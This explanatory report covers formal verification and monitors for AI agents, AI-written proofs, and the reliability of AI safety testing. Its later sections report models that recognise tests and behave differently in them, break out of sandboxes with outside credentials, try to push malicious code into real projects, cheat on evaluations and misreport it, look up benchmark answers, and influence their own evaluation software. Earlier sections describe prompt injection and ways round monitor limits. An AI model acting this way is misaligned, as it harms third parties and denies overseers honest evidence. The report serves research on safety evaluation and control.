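In the worst case, each extra undecided neuron doubles the work, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more. One VNN-COMP set turns logic puzzles into networks, and these puzzles belong to a class that no known method always solves quickly. The competition's tools solved these puzzles, which had at most 100 variables, but a method that is always fast on networks of any size would require a breakthrough in computer science.

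Better provers have more potential, because tighter bounds can remove the need for most splits. AI could speed up their development. Anthropic's Claude Code, directed by two researchers over two months, did most of the work on Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers penalised none of its answers in the main track. Developers could also train models to be easier to verify, although the results for the image classifiers show that larger models would still be harder to verify than smaller ones.

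A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what to prove, which faster computers and better provers would not supply. For an image classifier, the specification is simply that the label must not change. No such formula exists for "does not help anyone make a biological weapon". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls the claims that verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications". The standard language for writing these claims gained support in 2026 for comparing several networks and for more complex arithmetic, but it still describes only relations between numbers.

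The set of prompts is as hard to define as the harm. The VNN-COMP sentence classifiers come from two safety problems: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and handling medical questions safely. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a box can include points that match no real sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. It can also leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so a proof may not cover a sentence that matters.

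A developer could use a second network as a judge and try to prove that it never flags the first network's output. Similarly, in another VNN-COMP set, one network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. For a language model, the proof would have to cover both the model and the judge and, as with BEAVER, would be only as reliable as the judge.

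For now, these proofs are most useful for small networks with a narrow job, such as a filter that screens requests before they reach the language model. Proving that a filter's decision is stable could replace many of its repeated tests, but the model behind it would still need testing. It is also easier to write exact requirements for the ordinary software around a model, such as a rule that an agent may never open certain files.

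## Proofs about the software around a model

A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills can prove something about the program that sends the payments without proving anything about the language model. The model only produces text. To make a payment, it writes a request, which ordinary software passes to the bank. If every request first goes through a monitor, a small program that checks it against exact rules, engineers can prove that no forbidden payment gets through, whatever the model writes.

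Such a proof takes far less work than one about the model's billions of weights. It also still holds when the model changes, because it assumes nothing about how the model behaves, so a developer that releases a new model every few months can reuse it. But it covers only actions that pass through the monitor, so it cannot replace tests of what a model tells people, such as whether it helps a novice make a pathogen.

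### A payment agent with a spending limit

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent with two limits. No purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and the daily total may not exceed $250. To enforce these limits, an engineer has to write them as a formula. Let *a* be the amount of the proposed payment and *s* the total that the agent has already paid that day. Leaving out the approval route, the monitor allows a payment only if

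0 < *a* ≤ 100 and *s* + *a* ≤ 250

When the model proposes to pay $90 for paper, the monitor takes *a* from the request and *s* from its own records, ignoring anything the model has written about earlier spending. If both conditions hold, the monitor sends the payment and adds *a* to *s*. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model can try something else.

| Proposed payment | Already paid that day | Per-payment limit alone | Both limits |
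|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0 | Allow | Allow |
| $90 | $90 | Allow | Allow |
| $90 | $180 | Allow | Block |
| $60 | $180 | Allow | Allow |
| $120 | $240 | Block | Block |

The third row shows why the monitor needs a memory. Each $90 purchase is acceptable alone, but three of them exceed the daily limit. Cedar, a widely used rule language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot express a running total (InfoQ, 2026). Dogwood, a newer AWS language, adds conditions about earlier actions.

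The proof that spending never exceeds $250 a day has two steps. First, the total starts the day at zero. Second, the monitor sends a payment only if the new total would be at most $250, so no payment can take the total over the limit. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those no tester would think of. The condition that *a* is positive is also needed, because otherwise a request to pay −$200 could pass and lower the recorded total, making room for more spending.

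The proof also assumes that the monitor finishes one request before it starts the next. If the agent proposes its second and third purchases at the same time, the monitor may check both against a total of $90 and approve them, so the agent spends $270. The main research problem in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) is how to keep a decision valid until the action has taken effect.

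Even a perfectly enforced rule can fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the company set the limits to protect itself from fraud. If a criminal emails a fake invoice for $90, the agent can pay it without breaking either limit, because the formula doesn't include the recipient. At $250 a day, the company could lose $91,250 in a year.

The definition of a day can also cause trouble. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the running total covers a single session. AWS warns that a caller who controls the session ID can reset a similar limit, on the number of calls, by starting a new session. An agent that opened a new session after every $250 could exceed $250 in a day without breaking the formal rule.

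### Results from recent systems

More elaborate monitors also track where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced it. Before an agent sends an email to an outsider, FORGE uses these records to trace what could have influenced the email. It blocks the email if it finds both an untrusted document and a secret file, since the document may have contained an instruction to leak the file.

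On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated airline customer service, where breaking company policy often means failing the task, the task success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

In the customer service tests, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. The total delay can be much longer, partly because a blocked agent has to run another round of reasoning. In one set of tests on leaking information, run times rose by between 35% and 104%.

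*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns a written policy into rules for a monitor. The monitor then decides in microseconds without calling a model. On the same airline benchmark, 66.3% of an unmonitored agent's changes to bookings and other records broke the policy, compared with 2.6% under the monitor. In a simulated shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The monitor blocks everything that breaks its rules, so the remaining violations come from differences between those rules and the separate version of the policy used for scoring.

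On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the NOMOS monitor stopped every payment to the attacker's account, whereas 46.5% of attacks succeeded without it. Ordinary task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill. The policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before, so the monitor blocks payment of a real bill as well as a forged one. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the tricked agent instead sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

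A monitor that blocks actions one at a time can also leave an agent stranded halfway through a task that it cannot undo. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write its whole plan in a small formal language before it acts. An automated verifier, Dafny, checks that every path through the plan obeys the policy and that the plan cannot get stuck. In the paper's example, a plan to cancel a reservation omits a required check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent has touched the booking. A monitor still checks each action, because the agent may depart from its plan.

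He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best competing method, and no agent broke a formal rule. The absence of violations is to be expected, since the monitor blocks any action that breaks the rules and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. The higher success rate is better evidence that planning ahead helps.

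A monitor can be so strict that the agent becomes useless. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used AI to convert an 88-rule policy for handling medical records into the policy language Cedar, then replayed recorded runs of an agent through the result. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write to a record. Two of the rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have complied after the first refusal, but the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered and did not test whether the agent could still do its job.

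### Proved enforcement and unproved translation

FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor's records are accurate. Engineers can check both conditions by inspecting the software. But the guarantee covers only what the formal rules forbid. If an AI system translated those rules from ordinary language, that step "carries no formal guarantee", as Palumbo and colleagues write. The translation may omit a clause, add one or misstate a condition.

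Yu and colleagues counted some of these errors in rules that an open model, Gemma 4 26B, proposed from the written policies. They found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. Simple automatic checks repair or reject such rules.

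Those checks miss a rule that works but means the wrong thing. In a simulated phone company, one instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. A rule that allows too much is harder to find this way because it doesn't interrupt anything.

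*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of that more dangerous error. A musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her album. If the translation records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it. Later checks can't detect the mistake because they all use the same definition. AutoCedar therefore splits the policy into small statements and has a person or another model approve each one before it writes the final rules.

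In 200 cases with a correct policy for comparison, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. About one in nine of AutoCedar's policies was still wrong, even though automated checks had verified it against the approved statements.

Other tools look for contradictions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. Automated analysis finds this error at once. It would not detect a spending limit mistyped as $2,500 instead of $250, because a $2,500 limit is logically consistent.

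A developer with a monitor that has been proved correct can therefore drop many repeated tests of whether an agent can exceed a limit. It should spend some of the saved time having people review the rules and try to do harm without breaking them.

### How AI shortens proof writing

The payment proof takes two steps, but the monitor runs on an operating system, and a bug there could let an agent bypass the monitor. Proving an operating system correct used to take many years. seL4, verified in 2009, was the first general-purpose operating system kernel (the core that controls access to memory and devices) with such a proof. The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

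AI can take over much of this labour because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A small, trusted program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. If a model proposes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so engineers have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem, but not the model.

When a program repeats an operation, the hard part of proving something about it is often finding an invariant, a fact that stays true through every repetition. In the payment monitor, the invariant is that the day's total is at most $250. It has to be true at the start, remain true after each request and imply the property that the engineer wants to prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model guesses invariants and a conventional verifier tests each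 guess. With the best of five open models, the system solved 431 of 499 problems on a single local machine.

The number of attempts depends on how often the model's guesses succeed. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with four stages, from writing the program to the final proof. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *δ*, a stage takes 1/*δ* attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/*δ*. That is 8 attempts if *δ* is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.1. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula, but they used the same assumption about *δ*. A real model can get stuck on one step and never solve it, so a team still needs a time limit.

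AI systems quickly got better at writing proofs about programs during 2026. In February, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) noted that AI agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks but could not yet prove it correct. In March, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reported that ten agents had built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, without de Moura writing any of the code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested AI on seL4. Its system found up to 77.6% of the proofs in the evaluation, and experts who worked with it spent 71.1% less effort on writing proofs, on average.

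By September, many Claude Code agents working in parallel had helped verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the original seL4 proof. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop its framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. These figures don't give an exact speed-up, because proof length is a poor measure of difficulty and the two systems differ, but they show that a proof of this size no longer has to take years.

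Nobody had to read most of the xv6 proof, because Rocq checked it. The team did not have to trust most of the intermediate specifications either, because Rocq rejects the final theorem if the agents describe two parts of the system in incompatible ways. People still have to check that the final theorem is the one they want to prove and that the formal description of the hardware is accurate. The project found a bug in that description too.

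Sometimes a program can also write the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project to translate 1,276 statements from Rocq into Lean and prove each translation faithful. AI produced 97% of the verified translations without help, and the company estimates that the whole task would have taken people more than two and a half years of labour. Software could generate the definition of a correct translation for each statement because the original was already exact, which a company's policy on fraud is not.

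Formal proof is moving just as quickly in mathematics. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Anthropic finished formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean around the start of September 2026, and this "hardly caused a stir". The blog also reports that some researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way people can follow.

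### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending such proofs from a program's actions to their effects on the world. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

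For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would predict how each switching decision changes the load on every line. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year, and the verifier would have to prove that the system's plan stays within that limit. The payment monitor needs only a trivial world model, in which the bank transfers the amount the monitor sends.

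Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are physical. To prove that an AI system will not contribute to a pandemic, engineers would need to predict how molecules affect human bodies and how people behave, starting from detailed measurements of the world. Science cannot supply such models or measurements, and Dickson doubted that AI would change this soon. Someone would also have to inspect the physical equipment to confirm that it matches the proof's description.

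Proponents reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can give a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and the proof can then allow for the worst of them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a monitor that checks whether events still fit the model. If they stop fitting, a simpler backup controller can take over.

This answer works well for power grids and other machines that engineers already know how to model, but much less well for the harms that worry Dickson most. A model of how a conversation might influence someone, or of what a stranger might do with advice on biology, would have to allow for so many outcomes that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

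Dalrymple put the proposal into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in demanding industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA later cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that improving the tools they could use seemed a better investment than developing specialised AI.

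Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme. In her May 2026 thesis, she says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and she makes cybersecurity the first area of application. The world model in that area is mostly software, which avoids much of Dickson's objection. Verified components such as seL4 have also withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, which is an encouraging precedent.

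The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its funding for tools but still had some funding for applications to allocate. The thesis mostly sets out what the funded teams should build, and it does not present a finished system with the kind of guarantee the 2024 proposal described.

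## Models that recognise tests or work on the tools that test them

Unlike a proof about a monitor, which holds whatever the model does, a test shows only what the model did in the test, so evaluators have to infer how it will behave in use. Evaluation awareness can make that inference unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how such a model can hide its abilities or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that it might do so to improve its chance of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

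Automated tests are especially exposed to this problem, because any implausible detail that the auditor invents can give the test away.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but in only 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 96% of tests. In the other 4% it behaves as it would in real use. The measured rate is

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.296%

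or about 0.3%, roughly a seventeenth of the real rate. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.20% to 0.43%. With a million runs it would be about 0.29% to 0.31%. More runs of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A gate with a 1% limit would pass this model.

Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't help either. If the old model also misbehaved in 5% of real cases but recognised only half of its tests, its measured rate would be 2.55%. The new model would look more than eight times safer, even though both models misbehave equally often in real cases.

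Evaluators who know how many tests the model recognises can at least work out a worst case. Let *R* be the measured rate and *r* the share of tests recognised. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so all the violations come from the remaining share, 1 − *r*. The real rate is then

*R* / (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to the example. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, gives the number of violation-free runs that would support a real violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

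| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate | Worst-case real rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 2.55% | 5.1% | 600 |
| 96% | 0.30% | 7.4% | 7,500 |
| 100% | 0.1% | No limit | No number is enough |

The EU code asks developers to build safety margins into their decisions to allow for uncertainties in the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026), and this calculation is one way to set such a margin. It assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use, and it needs a reliable figure for *r*, which is hard to get.

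### How often models recognise tests

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, the highest recent figure. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

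Anthropic reported similar results in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic also looks for awareness that the model doesn't voice. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

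A model might, in 96% of runs, raise the possibility that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. The 43% figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Awareness could have led the model not to steal a password, or only to add a warning.

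Anthropic has tested the effect more directly on earlier models by suppressing the internal signals that represent being tested. With these signals suppressed, Claude Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception by Claude Opus 4.7 rose more than it had in the models before it. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested improves behaviour in tests, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because suppressing the signals may disrupt more than the model's awareness.

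This uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In principle, test awareness alone could explain this fall. A model that broke out 39% of the time when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did, would have a 3.1% rate overall if it recognised about 92% of the scenarios as tests. But Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios despite a lower awareness score than Mythos 5.2, which suggests that training explains at least part of the improvement. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of training or awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos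 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. At a gate that follows this advice, misbehaviour counts against a model even if it suspected a test, while good behaviour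 under the same suspicion counts for little.

Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest way to detect whether it recognises a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网's account of the institute's report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The absence of any mention of testing in a short test's transcript is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. Anthropic concedes in its August 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in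 AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Making automated tests more lifelike

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, is designed to remove clues that the target is being tested. Its realism classifier, itself a model, checks each message from the auditor before it reaches the target. If the message looks implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to rewrite.

Anthropic distinguishes clues that come from the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, from clues in the surroundings, such as a user who behaves oddly or tools that contradict each other. The classifier should remove only the second kind, because the test may need the first. For example, a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it some authority. The boundary is often unclear, and the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

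Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. Vague seeds had left the auditor to fill in the details, often unrealistically, so the new ones include more background and specific, varied names and places. They no longer include explicit statements that nobody is watching.

Anthropic measured the effect by running Petri on ten target models. On the Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2% and both together by 47.3%. If the two worked independently, the combined reduction would be about 51%, so they seem to remove largely different clues.

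These reductions are relative. A similar cut would lower the share of tests that the model in the worked example recognises from 96% to about 51%. The measured rate would rise from 0.3% to about 2.5%, still only half the real rate. Recognition would have to fall to about 10% to bring the measured rate within a tenth of the real one.

The figures are also based on what the models said, because Anthropic revised the scenarios until models mentioned testing less often. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much. A developer that keeps only the scenarios on which a model makes no comment might be choosing ones where the model recognises the test but doesn't say so. For most targets, rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same after the changes. Either awareness had little effect on these models, or they still recognised the tests and no longer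 mentioned it.

More recently, Anthropic has built scenarios from real transcripts of its staff's work and supported them with realistic infrastructure. This leaves the auditor less to invent, but it requires real records and more engineering, which uses up some of the time that automation saved. Anthropic still lists realism among the blind spots of its audit of Mythos 5.1, along with very long tasks, scenarios with several agents and tasks that are impossible to complete. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that model's system card, calls the effort to fool such capable models a losing battle. That may be right for wholly invented scenarios, but one built on a real software project gives a model far fewer signs that it is being tested.

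### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

A model can also affect its test results by working on the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, discloses that staff who were short of time relied heavily on the model to debug the software that evaluated it. They also used it to analyse results and fix problems as they arose.

Anthropic itself has named the risk that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it, particularly if a hurried team accepts code changes that nobody fully understands. Even a one-line change could distort the results. If a model breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 runs and the new line discards 50 of those 100 as software faults, the reported rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%, whether the error was deliberate or accidental.

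Anthropic judged that this was not a significant safety risk for Opus 4.6, based on its assessments of the model's alignment and dangerous capabilities. That judgement is plausible but partly circular, because some of those assessments may have run on software the model helped repair. Outside evidence was also limited. Apollo Research declined to assess the model formally, but in preliminary tests it found no flagrant misalignment and a great deal of evaluation awareness, according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

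The same model also found the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that a model should answer by researching on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and searched for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research. Recognising the test made it look better at research than it was. At a gate, an inflated score could delay a harmless model if the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, or cause a false pass if it measures safety.

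Cheating on evaluations is common. The AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 runs each on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers, and others probed the evaluation software. When asked afterwards, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which the institute takes as a sign that cheating depends more on training than on ability. On one task that a set-up mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The institute said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

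The institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, backed by people who read the records. It checked the monitor against examples that people had found, but still describes its counts of cheating as a lower bound.

### Auditors, judges and targets from the same family

An automated audit finds a problem only if the auditor creates a situation that brings it out and the judge recognises it. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as both auditor and judge when it audited Mythos 5.1. Closely related models may overlook the same situations and fail to flag the same problematic answers.

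Favouritism is the easier part of this to measure. In one test, Anthropic checked whether Claude models graded a transcript more generously when told that Claude had written it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed a clearer bias, according to hugobowne's *Section 4b*. This progress may not last, since Mythos 5.1 gave Claude models better grades than Mythos 5 did. A judge that shows no favouritism can also still share the blind spots of the model it is grading.

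A second judge is also less useful if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If the second judge misses 80% of the violations that the first one missed, as a closely related model might, both miss 8%. Adding the second judge then doubles the amount of grading but only reduces missed violations from 10% to 8%.

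Anthropic trained a version of Opus to reward hack, meaning that it earned its training rewards through shortcuts instead of doing the task. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, this model passed Anthropic's automated alignment assessments, and its overall score improved slightly. This shows that a whole automated audit can miss a tendency that developers deliberately trained into a model, though it doesn't show whether related models were the cause.

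### How tests wear out

Anthropic used to test whether Claude would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime in extreme fictional situations. In October 2025 it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often said it was being tested, and the suite consisted of many similar versions of only three scenarios. Anthropic expected that a model which recognised some versions as tests would recognise the rest, even when it didn't say so. Adding more versions of the same scenarios would therefore have provided little extra evidence.

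Repeated use makes a test less reliable even if the model never recognises it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which breaks a rule in 1% of cases. It tests each version 1,000 times and passes those with five or fewer violations. Any one version has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 75%. If the developer releases a version that passed, it will report a violation rate of 0.5% or less, although the true rate is 1%. Faster testing makes this mistake more likely, because developers can check every small change to a model with a test that takes an afternoon, but not with one that takes a month.

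Training against the test undermines the score more than luck does. The developer sees which scenarios the model fails and trains it on similar ones, and the score improves. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations that look like the test, and the developer cannot use the same test to find out which.

A test can also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic found that about half of its environments for training models to use computers either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Earlier models had been unable to find these openings, and nobody had checked again with newer ones. Even if a weaker model could not cheat on an evaluation, the evaluation needs to be checked for such openings before each new model takes it. Other tests become too easy. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on one of Anthropic's hacking evaluations, so that evaluation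 can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

### Fresh tests, other model families and human checks

A held-out test, which the people training the model never see, protects against both luck and training to the test. In the example with 20 versions, another 1,000 runs on the chosen version would show about ten violations, and the gate would probably stop it. If the developer has also trained on the test's scenarios, the held-out test needs new scenarios as well as new runs. The test also becomes less reliable with use, because the training team learns something about it from each result they see. A developer can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail and by replacing the test after a few uses. Replacing it is easier when automation lets a team build a scenario in minutes. But new scenarios from the same auditor may still share patterns that a model could learn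 to recognise.

Using models from different developers to run and judge tests reduces shared blind spots. For its Petri 2.0 results, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three. Disagreements between judges are also a quick way to choose transcripts for people to read. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that their verdict is correct.

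People should read a random sample of transcripts as well as those the judge ranks highest. Reading a hundred at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. Readers can spot an implausible scene or a run that the software wrongly discarded, although a model may notice clues that people don't.

A team can check the software by adding transcripts with known violations to the batch. If the software flags 50 out of 50 such transcripts, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of violations like those. This check takes almost no time once the transcripts exist. The target model should have no access to them, and someone other than the target should review every change to the code that selects or scores runs. An older model can do the debugging when people are short of time, though one from the same family may share the target's faults.

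None of these checks makes a test informative once the model has recognised it. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, interpretability research and reviews of how its staff use the model. Records of real work avoid much of the problem, because the situations are real even if the model suspects a test. But these records accumulate only once people use the model, so a shorter period of internal use produces fewer of them. Anthropic acknowledged that this left it with less evidence for some of its safety claims about Mythos 5.1.

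## Staging tests and deciding what to repeat after an update

A developer may train dozens of versions of a model between two releases. Even with automation, the developer cannot give each one new scenarios, judges from other companies and days of human reading. It can instead run a quick automated test, called a screen, on every version and have experts study only those it flags. The developer can also reuse evidence from an earlier version, if it can tell which evidence the latest change has made out of date.

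### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, of which 5 are dangerous. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous versions and 10% of the safe ones. On average it flags 4.5 dangerous versions and 9.5 safe ones, so experts carry out 14 studies instead of 100. If a screen takes a team one working day and an expert study takes ten, the total work falls from 1,000 days to 240.

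The experts also make mistakes. If they catch 95% of the dangerous versions they study, they would miss 0.25 on average when studying all 100 versions. With the screen, an average of 0.5 dangerous versions never reach the experts, who miss another 0.225 of the 4.5 that do. The expected total is 0.725 misses, almost three times as many as without the screen.

In general, if there are *D* dangerous versions, the screen flags a share *s* of them and the experts catch a share *e* of those, then

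expected misses = *D* × (1 − *s* × *e*)

Spending the saved time on more thorough expert studies helps less than it might seem. Even perfect experts would leave 0.5 misses in this example, because they never see the versions that the screen clears. To keep expected misses at or below a limit *M*, the developer needs a screen with

*s* ≥ (1 − *M*/*D*) / *e*

The table applies this to the example. Its last column shows how many known dangerous versions the screen would have to flag, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that it is sensitive enough.

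| Limit on expected misses | Sensitivity the screen needs | Dangerous versions it must flag in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.725 | 90% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 56 |
| 0.3 | 98.9% | 284 |
| 0.25 | 100% | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | Impossible | – |

No screen can meet the last limit, because the experts alone would miss more than that.

Developers have few dangerous models to test a screen on, so they would have to plant flaws in models. AuditBench's 56 flawed models would be just enough for the second row if a screen caught every one. A screen that caught only 58%, the success rate of AuditBench's investigator with its best tool, would miss 2.2 of the 5 dangerous versions. However, AuditBench's flaws were hidden tendencies. A screen for a dangerous skill can do better, unless the model hides the skill, because a benchmark measures it directly.

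A developer can make a screen more sensitive by lowering the score at which it flags a version. If a lower cut-off caught 99% of the dangerous versions but also flagged 40% of the safe ones, experts would have 43 studies to do, still less than half the full number, and the expected misses would fall to 0.30. The Frontier Model Forum recommends erring in this direction because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. It also suggests investigating a version that scores unexpectedly low, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

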